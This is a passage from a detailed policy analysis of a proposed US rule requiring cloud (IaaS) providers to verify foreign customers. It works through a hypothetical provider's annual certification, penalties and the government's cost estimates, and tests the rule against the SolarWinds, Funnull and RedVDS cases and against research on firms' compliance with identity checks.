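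An attacker who moves to a German server can still attack a hospital, though the Department might reply that he is no longer using American infrastructure, which is one of the results it wants. SIIA expects foreign providers to be less experienced at detecting malicious activity and less responsive to American investigators, who could then have no American company to subpoena. The Department has not published a response to these objections, which are among the nearly 500 comments it received on the proposal, according to Friedman.

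## A provider certifies its program each year, and what the program would cost

Lakeside Hosting would have to report to the Department on its own identity checks and on Thermaic's. Section 7.304 of the proposed rule would require an initial certification form and another every year. This example assumes that the rule is in force and that Lakeside files its first form on March 1, 2027. Lakeside has 85 employees, 30,000 customers (6,000 of them foreign) and one foreign reseller.

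### The first form

| Entry on the form | What Lakeside might write |
| --- | --- |
| Tools for verifying foreign customers | Software that reads passport chips for large rentals; card and telephone checks for single small servers |
| How customers report ownership changes, and how Lakeside rechecks its information | Terms of service require prompt notice; staff recheck the largest accounts every year |
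| Tools for detecting malicious activity, and how Lakeside uses them | An alarm for sudden bursts of outgoing email; two employees who read complaints from outsiders |
| How Lakeside reports suspected attacks | The security manager contacts the FBI |
| How Lakeside makes foreign resellers keep a CIP | A clause in the resale contract |
| Services and customer bases abroad, employees, customers | Virtual and dedicated servers, sold mainly in Latin America and southern Europe; 85 employees; 30,000 customers |
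| Foreign resellers | Thermaic Cloud, Thessaloniki |
| Foreign customers' accounts that Lakeside has not verified | 40, with details of each |
| Person responsible for the CIP | Name, title, email address and telephone number |

Lakeside would also have to describe how it identifies foreign customers who train large AI models, and attest that its written CIP meets the requirements of § 7.302. It would not have to attach the CIP, but the Department could ask for it later.

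The entry on malicious activity has no matching duty in the CIP, since Section 7.302 requires Lakeside to identify its customers but not to watch for attacks. A provider with no detection tools could write "none" and still truthfully attest that its CIP complies, though the Department might then examine it more closely. The answers would also be useful to attackers, since together they would describe how American hosting companies look for intruders. Subpart D contains no confidentiality rule for the forms, though other laws may protect them.

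Another entry is ambiguous. Lakeside must give the number and locations of "the IaaS provider's foreign beneficial owners", which literally means foreigners who own Lakeside. But the rule defines a beneficial owner as someone who owns or controls a customer, so the Department may have meant the foreign owners of Lakeside's customers. The number could be zero under the first reading and in the thousands under the second.

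The form also doesn't require Lakeside to report how many foreign customers it has, which the Department would need to know to interpret the other figures. Lakeside must report its total number of customers and its number of unverified foreign accounts, and its description of customer bases abroad might include the number of foreign customers. Forty unverified accounts would be a poor result for a provider with 400 foreign customers but a good one for a provider with 40,000.

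### The unverified accounts

Lakeside's 40 unverified accounts are probably old ones, because it would have to verify new foreign customers before opening their accounts. For each of the 40, it would have to give five details. Its entry for one account might read:

- Date Lakeside opened the account: May 4, 2025.
- Plan for verifying the customer: request a passport scan by March 15, 2027, and send a reminder on April 1.
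- Nature of the account: one small virtual server that hosts a website.
- Date Lakeside will close the account if the customer remains unverified: April 30, 2027.
- Steps to stop the customer from coming back: refuse sign-ups that use the same card or telephone number.

The form does not require customers' names, so Lakeside could identify the accounts by number. The proposed text sets no limit on how late the closing date can be. Lakeside could write April 2030, and it would be up to the Department to object.

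The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that a whole certification would take a manager 8 to 24 hours and a lawyer 5 hours. If each unverified account took ten minutes to describe, Lakeside's 40 would take almost seven hours, nearly all of the manager's time in the low estimate. If the final rule covered existing customers and Lakeside had verified only half of its 6,000 foreign customers by the filing date, describing the other 3,000 accounts would take 500 hours. The Department could prevent this by letting providers describe similar accounts in groups.

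### The yearly filing

Lakeside would have to file its next form by the anniversary of its last filing, and could file up to 60 calendar days early. After a first filing on March 1, 2027, the window would run from January 1 to March 1, 2028. Filing early would also make the following year's deadline earlier. If Lakeside filed on January 10, 2028, its next deadline would be January 10, 2029, instead of March 1.

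The second form would update everything in the first and add six attestations. Lakeside would attest that, since its last certification, it has:

1. reviewed its CIP;
2. updated the CIP for changes in its services;
3. updated the CIP for changes in the threat landscape;
4. ensured that the CIP complies with the rule;
5. tracked how many times it could not verify a customer;
6. recorded how it resolved each of those cases.

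The third attestation would probably take the most work. The rule defines the threat landscape as the "geopolitical, economic, and technological factors" that affect identity checks. For Lakeside, that might mean learning that criminals have begun using AI-generated faces to pass video checks, and changing its own check in response. A large provider has staff who follow such threats, but Lakeside would have to assign someone or pay a consultant.

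In the fifth attestation, Lakeside would attest that it had tracked the number of verification failures, but the proposed text does not require it to state the number. In the preamble, the Department says the provider would indicate how often it failed to verify a foreign customer in the previous calendar year. Its paperwork analysis adds the number of times the provider refused to open an account. Those two figures would be among the most useful on the form, because a provider that never refuses anyone has either had no customers it should refuse or checked them carelessly. The final rule should explicitly require both.

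The Department would let a provider submit its resellers' yearly forms together, but the forms might be due at different times. If Lakeside signed Thermaic on June 1, 2027, and filed Thermaic's first form that day, the window for Thermaic's next form would run from April 2 to June 1, 2028. Lakeside's own window would already have closed. A provider with fifty resellers could have fifty deadlines a year, unless the Department read the text as tying all of them to the provider's own filing date.

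### Changes between filings, and new providers

Between annual certifications, Lakeside would have to notify the Department of a significant change in its operations or corporate structure, a material change to its CIP, or a new contact person for its own CIP or Thermaic's. Replacing passport checks with telephone codes in September 2027, for example, would clearly be a material change. The proposed rule sets no deadline for these notices, so Lakeside would not know whether a week was too long.

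It is also unclear whether such a notice changes when the next annual certification is due, because the filing window depends on the date of the provider's "previous notification". If a notice on September 1, 2027, counted, Lakeside's next window would be July 3 to September 1, 2028, and a form filed in January 2028 would be too early. The Department almost certainly did not intend this. Changing "notification" to "certification" would remove the ambiguity.

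Lakeside would have a strong reason to send these notices promptly, because under § 7.309 a statement to the Department remains in effect until the provider corrects it. If Lakeside wrote in March that it checks passports and stopped checking them in September, the March statement could become misleading even if no one at Lakeside lied.

A new provider would have to file its first form before giving any foreign customer an account. It could serve Americans from the day it opened, after checking that they are American. Its form would be short, with no customers, resellers or unverified accounts to report. The proposed rule requires the provider only to notify the Department, so it could apparently accept foreign customers as soon as it filed, without waiting for approval. The Department did ask commenters whether it should receive and approve every CIP. Approval would catch bad programs early,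 but a new company could lose months of foreign sales while it waited.

### What the Department could do with the form

The Department would review the forms and could then ask for the CIP itself. Lakeside would have ten calendar days to send it, the same deadline as for Thermaic's CIP. If the Department found that the CIP did not meet § 7.302, it would tell Lakeside what was wrong and set a reasonable time to fix it. Lakeside would then have to submit the corrected CIP for another inspection.

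The Department could also carry out a compliance assessment, a broader examination, at any time. It would choose providers based on risk, using the forms, public information and anything else it obtained. A security company's report that attackers often rent from Lakeside could be enough to prompt an assessment, as could a missing certification or a failure to carry out measures the Department had recommended earlier.

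During an assessment, the Department could request an audit of Lakeside's procedures. The text doesn't specify who would conduct or pay for it, and the Department asked commenters whether to require internal or outside audits. After the assessment, the Department could recommend remedies, identify special measures that Lakeside must take, or review Lakeside's transactions under a separate part of its regulations, which allows it to prohibit certain technology deals. Lakeside could apparently decline a recommendation, but doing so would make another assessment more likely. Because § 7.309 forbids ignoring the terms of a notice or order, Lakeside would be wise to ask whether it had received one of those or only a recommendation.

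How often any of this would happen depends on staff. The Department expected reviewing the forms to cost the government $409,200, based on 500 notifications, two reviewers and ten hours "each". But at the stated rate of $102.30 an hour, two reviewers spending ten hours apiece on each notification would cost $1,023,000. The published total covers only 4,000 hours, or two people working full time. If all 1,837 firms in the Department's high estimate filed one form and each form took ten hours to review, the Department would need about nine people. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expects far more providers than that and argues that too small a staff would undermine the rule's effectiveness. With two reviewers, the Department would probably read most forms quickly and learn about a weak CIP only after an attack.

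### Violations and penalties

Section 7.309 lists eight kinds of prohibited conduct.

| Prohibited conduct | Example at Lakeside |
| --- | --- |
| Doing anything the regulations in part 7 prohibit, or conspiring to do it | Agreeing with a reseller to skip identity checks |
| Failing to file a required report or certification, or to comply with a notice or order | Missing the deadline of March 1, 2028 |
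| Failing to implement or maintain a CIP, or dealing with a foreign reseller that fails to | Promising passport checks in the CIP but never making them |
| Serving a foreign person while disobeying a direction or condition | Renting to someone whom the Secretary of Commerce has barred |
| Helping someone else disobey a direction or condition | Advising the barred customer on how to rent from a competitor |
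| Attempting or soliciting such a violation | Offering the barred customer an account under another name |
| Failing to carry out a suspension under the AI reporting section | Continuing to serve a reseller that withholds those reports |
| Making a false or misleading statement, or concealing a material fact | Reporting no unverified accounts when there are 40 |

The penalties come from IEEPA, which sets the maximum civil penalty per violation at a fixed amount or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount from $250,000 to $377,700 by January 2025 and may have raised it since. The fixed amount would always be the maximum for a $5-a-month server, but the maximum for a $1 million reseller contract would be $2 million.

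A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Anyone who knowingly and willfully put false information on the form, including the manager who signs Lakeside's, could also face up to five years in prison under the general law against false statements to the government.

The text does not say what counts as one violation. Suppose Lakeside opened 1,500 foreign accounts in a year with a check that the Department later found too weak. That could be one violation, for an inadequate CIP, or 1,500, one for each account. At $250,000 each, 1,500 violations would carry a maximum penalty of $375 million. The Department would be very unlikely to seek anything close to that, but Lakeside's lawyers would know that it could. This ambiguity supports the Coalition's prediction that providers would check too much as a precaution.

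The text also does not protect a provider that corrects its mistakes. Lakeside could fix every shortcoming the Department identified, on time, and still face a civil penalty for the period before the fix. It would receive a written notice and have 30 days to contest the penalty. The Secretary would then decide within another 30 days, without an independent hearing. If Lakeside refused to pay, the government could sue in federal court. Excusing first-time shortcomings that a provider corrects by the deadline would place little burden on the Department and might encourage providers to report problems.

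### How the Department estimated the cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would cost providers between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year in total. The range is wide mainly because the Bureau did not know how many companies the rule would cover. Its estimates ran from 25, a core group of IaaS providers, to 1,837, which adds every American firm that the Census Bureau classifies as a telecommunications reseller, although the Commerce Department thought most of these resellers sell no IaaS.

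| Task | One provider, per year | All providers, low | All providers, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning about the rule | $240 | $3,004 | $0.4 million |
| Writing a CIP | $1,256 | $25,122 | $2.3 million |
| Verifying new foreign customers | $3,894 to $38,940 | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the CIP | $4,872 to $39,624 | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Certifying | $1,729 to $3,617 | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
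| Educating foreign resellers | $2,093 | $13,082 | $2.9 million |
| Handling reports from foreign resellers and on AI training | $4,084 to $11,000 | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| Total | $18,168 to $96,770 | $276,633 | $171.7 million |

The Department converted the one-time costs of learning about the rule, writing a CIP and educating resellers into yearly amounts over ten years, using interest rates of 7 percent and 3 percent. Its published range runs from the low total at 3 percent ($270,672) to the high total at 7 percent. For the totals across all providers, the Department also assumed that some firms already do the work or have no foreign resellers.

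The Department estimated that verifying new foreign accounts would cost each provider $3,894 to $38,940 a year. It assumed that a provider would open 100 to 1,000 such accounts a year and spend 20 minutes verifying each one, at $118 an hour. That rate is twice a manager's average wage, to allow for benefits and overhead. Each check would cost about $39, which a customer paying $5 a month would take almost eight months to cover.

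Verification and updates together make up about 84 percent of the high total. In the high case, each provider would update its CIP three times a year at $13,208 per update, which is more than the $9,440 the Department allowed for writing the CIP. The Department counted lawyers' time for updates but not for the original document. With one update a year, the high total would fall to about $123 million.

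These averages don't show how the cost would fall on small companies. Prairie Web, the reseller in Omaha, has no foreign resellers of its own. If it opened 50 foreign accounts a year, it would pay about $10,000 under the low estimates, or $201 per account. Most of that would be the fixed cost of maintaining and certifying a CIP. Prairie Web could probably save some of it by adopting Lakeside's CIP, but the Department left that saving out of its calculation. The Department considered exempting small companies altogether but rejected this because attackers could then rent from them.

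### A provider with a million new foreign accounts

The assumption of 100 to 1,000 new accounts fits Lakeside far better than it fits the largest cloud companies. The Department said four large providers dominate the market, but it gave no data on how many foreign customers any of them sign up. A million new foreign accounts a year, about 2,700 a day, seems possible for one of them if it offers free trials worldwide.

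At the Department's rate, this provider would spend about $39 million a year on verification, which would take about 165 full-time employees. The cost is more than half of the Department's high estimate for verification by all 1,837 firms.

A company with a million customers would buy or build software to check them and have employees review only the cases the software could not settle. The cost per account would then be the price of an automated check plus $39 times the share of accounts that need an employee's review. The Department did not give a price for automated checks, so the prices and shares below are assumptions.

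| Method | Price per automated check | Share needing an employee | Yearly cost for one million accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees check everyone | None | 100 percent | $38.9 million |
| Cheap and reliable software | $1 | 2 percent | $1.8 million |
| Middling software | $2 | 5 percent | $3.9 million |
| Expensive software, many hard cases | $5 | 10 percent | $8.9 million |

Automation would probably cut the cost by three-quarters or more. With the middling software, half of the remaining cost would come from the one customer in twenty whose documents it can't verify. Checking someone like Yuliia, whose name has two spellings, would cost about twenty times as much as checking most customers. A provider could save money by refusing such customers without further review, and the proposed redress provision is too vague to prevent this.

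The Internet Infrastructure Coalition reaches a much higher figure, citing a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on a single know-your-customer review. At those prices, a million accounts would cost between $500 million and $4.5 billion. But the same banks took 31 to 210 days per review, which suggests they were reviewing complicated business clients, not people opening ordinary accounts online. The comparison is fairer for a customer like Kestrel Maps with a holding company above it, because Lakeside would need more than twenty minutes to obtain ownership records and judge who controls whom.

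### What the estimate leaves out

The Department counted the time providers would spend on the new duties, and little else. Several costs are missing:

- Existing customers. The estimate covers only new accounts. If the final rule covered old ones too, checking Lakeside's 6,000 foreign customers would cost about $234,000 at the Department's rate, more than twice the high estimate for one provider's whole yearly cost.
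- American customers. Even one minute each to check three million American sign-ups would cost a large provider $5.9 million.
- Several people per account. A company with three foreign beneficial owners would need at least three identity checks, but the estimate allows 20 minutes per account.
- Systems and security. The Department listed a secure record-keeping system among the tasks, but the only cost it entered for them was the manager's 20 minutes per account. Software, storage, audits and the cost of a breach are all missing.
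- Resellers' own costs, such as Thermaic's spending on its CIP.
- Lost sales. If 5 percent of Lakeside's foreign customers left, and each paid $60 a year, it would lose $18,000 a year. That is about as much as the low estimate for its entire compliance cost.

Other errors raised the estimate. Besides assuming manual checks, the Department assumed that every company would write its own CIP and that none would obtain an exemption. It also counted more than 1,800 telecommunications resellers that may never have rented out a server.

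The Coalition argues that the Census category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting fits better. That category contained more than 17,000 firms in 2021. If each paid the Department's high-case average of about $93,000, the total would be $1.6 billion a year. At the low-case average, it would be $188 million, still above the Department's highest figure. Some of those firms process data for clients and rent no servers, so the true number is probably lower. The category is still a more sensible starting point than a list of telephone companies, and the Department could narrow it by surveying a sample of the firms.

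### Industry's objections to the cost

Several groups argued in 2024 that the rule would be expensive and that the money would be better spent elsewhere. CCIA expects providers to cut free security services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic, because they could no longer afford them. It notes that small businesses and civil society groups benefit from these services. This is one of the better cost arguments, because the Department's definition of IaaS includes content delivery networks, which often come with that kind of protection. Providers would have to check every foreign user of a free service and would have no revenue from those users to cover the cost. Automated checks would reduce the loss, but a dollar or two per user is still a lot for something the provider gives away.

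CCIA also argues that money spent on identity checks would come out of security budgets. That may be true of a company like Lakeside, where the same few people would do both jobs, but it is less plausible for the largest providers, which could hire more staff.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objects to the delay as well as the expense. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* describes identity verification as manual work wherever electronic identification is not widely available. Providers would have to examine identity papers and business registrations from around the world, in many languages and without meeting the customer. ITIF expects slower sign-ups to make American providers less attractive abroad. The objection seems overstated for individuals, since software can read the chip in an electronic passport in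 seconds, but it is more convincing for companies. A Lakeside employee could easily spend an afternoon checking a Greek shipping firm's registration papers.

Some companies asked for a narrower rule rather than no rule. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, reports that Microsoft asked the Department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and reduce the amount of data that providers must collect. Friedman also reports, in *BSA's Commerce comments address reducing costs for IaaS providers*, that BSA asked for a narrower scope to reduce costs. Narrowing the rule by risk would probably save more than shortening the list of data, because large providers already collect most of the items and checking them is the expensive step.

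### Benefits without a price

The Department did not put a value on the rule's benefits, acknowledging that it lacked the data. Instead, it described in general terms the harm that attacks cause, which it called "undoubtedly high". The rule's benefit would be only the part of that harm that identity checks prevent, plus the value of the records to investigators.

Whether the rule would pay for itself depends heavily on the missing numbers. If attacks from rented American servers cost the country $10 billion a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the rule would break even at the Department's high estimate of $171.7 million by preventing about 1.7 percent of the harm. At $1.6 billion, it would have to prevent about 16 percent, which is a lot to expect of a check that a competent forger can pass.

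ITIF argues that the government has published too little about how attackers use rented servers for anyone to judge whether the rule is worth its cost. The Coalition contends that adopting the rule without properly weighing its costs would be arbitrary and therefore unlawful under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. The Department could answer that Trump's order directs it to propose a rule whether or not the benefits can be measured, and that some national security benefits never can be. That answer is reasonable for the benefits, but it doesn't excuse the weak cost figures, which the Department could improve by asking the largest providers how many foreign accounts they open each year. The certification form has no entry for that number, so it wouldn't fill the gap even after the rule took effect.

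## An attacker rents servers under a false name

Lucía, Yuliia and the owners of Kestrel Maps all told Lakeside Hosting the truth. Suppose someone abroad now signs up as "Martin Keller", a name he made up, rents a small server and uses it to break into an accounting firm in Ohio. He is invented too, but attackers like him are the reason for the proposed rule. An identity check could hinder him in three ways:

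- It could deter the rental. He gives up, or the check takes so long that the server is no longer worth having.
- It could link his accounts. He also rents servers as "Anna Roth" and "Paul Stein", and a shared card or telephone number lets Lakeside close all three once it catches one.
- It could leave a trail. After the break-in, investigators obtain Lakeside's file and find something in it that leads to him.

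To deter the attacker, an identity check has to happen before the server runs and require him to spend time or money. Linking his accounts requires someone to compare customer files. The proposed rule would not create a shared database, so investigators looking for his accounts elsewhere would have to approach providers one at a time. To trace him, they would need at least one true detail in the records, which he may have left by accident.

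Three documented cases give some idea of how much each effect would have mattered. The ratings below are judgments, since no such rule was in force.

| Case | Deterring the rental | Linking accounts | Giving investigators a trail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Unlikely | Possible, if the intruders repeated a payment source or log-in address | Weak on who they were, perhaps better on who the victims were |
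| Funnull, sanctioned in 2025 | Likely to slow it, unless it used hijacked accounts | Likely within one provider | Little to add about the company, and little about its clients |
| RedVDS, disrupted in 2026 | Likely at American hosts, with no effect elsewhere | Little to add, because researchers had an easier method | Possible for the operators, poor for their clients |

### The SolarWinds intrusions

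In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in updates to Orion, network-management software made by the Texas company SolarWinds. About 16,000 customers downloaded the updates, and the intruders chose about 100 of those customers for further attack, according to Zero Day's *Research Uncovers New Command Servers Used in SolarWinds Campaign*. The US government attributes the campaign to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

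The hidden code needed instructions from command servers, which were computers that the intruders controlled. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported in *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* that the intruders used virtual private servers for most of their communications. They often chose IP addresses in the victim's own country and changed them frequently. This closely resembles the behavior Trump complained of in Order 13984.

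RiskIQ, a security company, found that all the first-stage command servers and some of the second-stage ones were in the United States, while nearly all the third-stage servers were abroad. RiskIQ told Duo, another security company, that the intruders probably chose American servers at first to avoid the attention of the National Security Agency and because domestic traffic looks more ordinary. A table in DomainTools' *Change in Perspective on the Utility of SUNBURST-Related Network Indicators* shows that some related addresses belonged to Amazon and to small hosts such as QuickPacket, and others to companies abroad. The proposed rule would have covered the servers that belonged to American providers.

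The checks would probably not have stopped the SVR from renting servers. The intruders registered servers and domain names under different names over several years, and left many of the domain names unused for a year or more. An intelligence service that plans this far ahead can wait a few days for an identity check and have convincing documents ready. It could also have posed as an American customer.

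The checks would have made the operation harder, though. The intruders used a separate server for each victim. Investigators knew of about three dozen command servers before RiskIQ found 18 more, for a total of about 54. If the SVR had needed a separate verified identity for each server, it would have had to prepare several dozen and keep them from being linked. A large intelligence service could probably have done that with some inconvenience.

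RiskIQ linked the 18 servers to the campaign without knowing any customer's name. It compared the text each server returned to computers that contacted it, and the servers' encryption certificates, most of which came from a single issuer. The hosting companies could have looked for patterns that outsiders can't see, such as one payment source behind several names, or log-ins to different accounts from the same IP address. The proposed rule would have required them to keep that data for foreign customers. But the intruders took great care to avoid patterns, so the companies could not have counted on finding any.

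The customer records would still have existed when investigators needed them. RiskIQ found that two of the command servers were already active in February 2020, and CISA issued its emergency directive that December, within the two-year retention period. Most of the records would presumably have held false names. The government publicly attributed the campaign to the SVR by April 2021 without any such rule, so it did not need verified customer records to identify who was responsible.

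The files might have been more useful for finding victims, which is one of the Bureau of Industry and Security's reasons for the rule. Each victim had its own server, so a host that linked another server to a known account would probably have led investigators to another victim.

CISA found that the intruders also entered some networks by guessing passwords or using poorly secured administrator accounts, then moved around with stolen or forged log-in tokens. An identity check on new cloud customers would not have affected these steps, which involved no rented servers.

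### Funnull

Funnull, a company in the Philippines, supplied IP addresses and website templates to scammers who befriend people online and persuade them to put money into fake cryptocurrency investment sites. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, which announced sanctions on Funnull in May 2025, links the company to most of the virtual-currency scam websites reported to the FBI. American victims of these sites had reported losing more than $200 million, an average of more than $150,000 each.

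Reports differ on how Funnull obtained its addresses. The Treasury says it bought them in bulk from major cloud companies worldwide and sold them to criminals. *Infrastructure Laundering*, by the security company Silent Push, describes more than 1,200 addresses rented from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. Silent Push saw signs that Funnull had used stolen or fraudulent accounts, but cautioned that outsiders can see little of this. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reported Amazon's reply that the accounts used "fraudulent methods" to get servers temporarily and never paid for them. Amazon said it had suspended every account it knew to be involved.

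The rule's effect would depend on how Funnull got its addresses. If it bought them openly, it was a foreign reseller, and its American providers would have had to make it run a CIP or drop it. If it opened accounts with false details and bad cards, the relevant safeguard would have been the identity check at sign-up. If it took over honest customers' accounts, neither duty would have helped much, because the provider would already have verified the real owner. At most, the log of IP addresses might have shown that someone else was using the account.

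The sign-up check looks most promising against Funnull. Amazon and Microsoft were already finding and closing its accounts, but it kept acquiring new addresses every few weeks. Because it needed a steady supply, a delay on each new account would have hurt it far more than it would have hurt the SVR. Its methods also resemble the mass sign-ups that NIST designed IAL1 to stop.

It is hard to judge how much an identity check would have hindered Funnull, because one account can hold many addresses. Funnull would have needed about 240 accounts for its 1,200 Amazon addresses if each held five, but only 12 if each held 100. A criminal business could probably find 12 usable identities easily. A provider could make the check more effective by limiting how many addresses a newly verified customer can rent, but the proposed rule would not require a limit.

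Customer identification would have added little to the evidence. The Treasury identified Funnull and one of its administrators, a Chinese national named Liu Lizhi, who had spreadsheets and other documents on its employees and their work. Investigators would also have wanted to know who Funnull's clients were, but a reseller that knowingly serves scammers will not keep honest records on them, even if its CIP requires it.

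The sanctions generally bar Americans from doing business with Funnull or Liu, and the Treasury can penalize a provider that does so unknowingly. Providers therefore already have some reason to check who their customers are. But a provider can refuse Funnull only if it recognizes the company behind the name on the form, so a better check at sign-up would make both the sanctions and the proposed rule's special measures easier to apply.

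### RedVDS

Microsoft (2026) announced in January 2026 that it had disrupted RedVDS, a service that criminals used to send fraudulent emails in bulk and host scam websites. RedVDS rented out virtual Windows computers from $24 a month but owned no data centers. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft, Law Enforcement Disrupt RedVDS Global Cybercrime Service* (2026) reports that RedVDS's operators, whom Microsoft calls Storm-2470, rented servers from hosting companies in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands.

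Microsoft reported that customers paid in cryptocurrency, often Bitcoin, and that RedVDS stated in its terms of service that it kept no activity logs. Investigators would therefore have found only RedVDS, or whatever name it rented under, in a host's records. The Department described this reseller problem in 2024.

If its operators were foreign, RedVDS would have been a foreign reseller under the proposed rule, and its terms of service alone would have been strong evidence that it kept no proper records. But the operators could have concealed the resale or rented as an ordinary company, and a host would then have needed another reason to investigate.

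RedVDS made all its machines from one copy of Windows, which left a fairly obvious sign. ITPro reports that every machine Microsoft identified had the same computer name, whereas legitimate providers give each machine a random one. Microsoft could use the shared name to connect servers at different hosts, which it could not have done from any single host's customer files. The proposed rule would not require providers to look for such signs.

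RedVDS could not have complied with the reseller duty without losing its main attraction, so the duty would probably have driven it away from American hosts. That would have been inconvenient, since scammers may want IP addresses that look local to American victims, but RedVDS already had suppliers in four other countries and would probably have stayed in business.

### The argument over effectiveness

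These cases support part of the argument made by skeptics, who expect attackers to use false papers or front persons, take over honest customers' accounts, or rent from providers outside the United States. The commenters who made a version of this prediction in 2021 were thinking mainly of capable attackers, and the SolarWinds intruders fit that description.

ITIF, the think tank that also objected to the rule's cost, argues that the measures would be ineffective because the people the government most wants to find are the most likely to adapt, and that any identity requirement should assume this. ITIF also doubts that the records would help much, since the information useful against an attack varies with the situation. It adds that banks can see their customers' transactions, whereas cloud providers generally can't see what customers do on their servers. That comparison concerns reporting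 suspicious activity, which the identification duties do not include, so it is a weaker argument against keeping records of who rented a server.

ITIF's main example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that prepared to disrupt American infrastructure. The group used valid accounts and kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. ITIF is probably right that the rule would not have stopped it. But the example mostly shows that some serious attacks are outside the rule's reach. It is weak evidence of how the rule would affect attackers who need to rent servers cheaply and often.

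ITIF's argument is weakest on that second group. A business that rents out computers for $24 a month has thin margins, and so do many of its customers. An extra cost of $20 per identity would be trivial for the SVR but could nearly double the first month's price for a small-time scammer. Checks could also increase demand for hijacked accounts, which would harm the customers who lose them. Providers could reduce that risk by protecting existing accounts better, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at log-in. The proposed rule focuses on opening accounts and does little to prevent someone from taking one over.

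ITIF would prefer to reverse the structure of the rule. Providers with good security practices would get a clear and lasting exemption, and the government would place extra duties on those that do too little or refuse to cooperate, so more of the cost would fall on them. The Department would have to know which providers attract abuse and keep up as attackers moved between hosts.

Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), start from similar premises but reach the opposite conclusion. They call customer identification an important step "despite its limitations" and expect effective customer identification programs (CIPs) to help providers identify potentially malicious actors. They advise the Department to proceed with only the identification requirements, refine them with providers so that they work without becoming too costly, and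 delay the AI reporting requirements until allies adopt matching rules.

CSET and ITIF both recognize that customers can go to foreign providers. ITIF therefore doubts the whole approach. Feldgoise and Dohmen of CSET accept that a rule for American providers alone would not keep attackers off rented servers worldwide, so they recommend recruiting allies.

The RedVDS case supports CSET on this point, because all five countries where RedVDS is known to have rented servers are NATO members. If those governments had imposed similar requirements, RedVDS would have had to replace every known supplier. It would probably have found new ones elsewhere, but banks and email services can more easily distrust traffic from an unfamiliar host in a distant country. The case for the rule is therefore much stronger if allies join, and nobody knows yet whether they would.

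### Do firms obey identity rules?

If providers neglected identity checks, attackers might not need to deceive anyone. The best evidence on this comes from political scientists who wrote to firms as prospective customers and recorded the replies.

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman began with company-formation agents, which set up companies for clients. International standards call for these agents to establish who really owns a company, because criminals can hide money in shell companies, which do no real business of their own. In 2010 and 2011 the researchers emailed 3,773 agents in more than 170 jurisdictions, posing as 21 fictitious consultants. The consultants said they wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential, and asked what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need. The researchers emailed each agent twice,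 at least three months apart, and varied the consultant's nationality and the wording to suggest more or less risk.

A second round followed in 2020 and 2021. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compare the two.

| Outcome | 2010–11, all countries | 2010–11, United States | 2020–21, all countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emails sent | 7,146 | 2,996 | About 5,400 |
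| No reply | 4,365 | 2,336 | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 747 | 324 | 14.5% |
| Asked for identity documents | 1,418 | 62 | 14.7% |
| Asked for none | 616 | 274 | 10% |
| Share of replies that asked for none | 22% | 42% | About a quarter |

The published percentages for 2020–21 add up to slightly more than 100. In the first round, about half of the replies that requested documents allowed an uncertified copy, which the researchers counted as only partial compliance. The American result is worse than the last row suggests, because nearly half of the replies were refusals. Of the 336 American replies that offered to form a company, 274 (82 percent) requested no identity document.

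On average, a customer would have had to approach more than 25 agents in offshore financial centers to find one that asked for no identification, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies*, a peer-reviewed study of 1,639 firms in 176 countries by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that OECD firms were significantly less compliant than firms in developing countries.

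The worldwide average number of approaches needed to buy an untraceable company fell from about 11 to 10 between the two rounds. The researchers treat the comparison cautiously because they searched for agents differently the second time and the industry had changed. Still, the figures show no sign of improvement in a decade when many countries tightened their rules.

The later experiment tested banks, which face far closer supervision. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) describe setting up real companies in places with different reputations and having research assistants ask for bank accounts. Companies in Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk comparison. Others were in tax havens such as the British Virgin Islands, in Bangladesh and Papua New Guinea, which rank poorly for corruption, and in Pakistan, to suggest a risk of terrorist financing. Some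 of the emails stressed secrecy or mentioned legal penalties. The researchers wrote to about 5,000 banks three times each, and to about 7,000 intermediaries that help clients open accounts.

The banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7 percent. Their answers barely changed with the customer's risk. Banks refused or ignored the Pakistani entities and the secretive customers more often, but they did not examine them more carefully. The stated size of the business, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, made no significant difference either. Before seeing the results, 116 scholars had predicted that banks would respond strongly to risk.

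ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that about a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner. Any representative's documents might therefore have been enough.

*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the peer-reviewed version, suggests that banks routinely follow standard procedures instead of judging each customer. That would explain why they were indifferent to both profit and risk. A bank knowingly taking chances for money would presumably have preferred the larger customers.

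### How far the results carry over

The American company agents are a poor guide to how cloud providers would behave under the rule, because the United States did not regulate the agents at the time. Their results resemble what providers do now, when nobody requires them to identify customers. The offshore agents are closer to the situation the rule would create. Their governments had tightened the law under international pressure, and these agents asked for documents much more often than the American ones. Even so, the strictness of a country's rules accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in how well its agents complied.

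The bank results matter more for the proposed rule because its standard is also risk-based. Banks had applied that principle for years, under pressure from billions of dollars in fines, and still treated nearly everyone the same, so a hosting company with 85 employees might well do no better.

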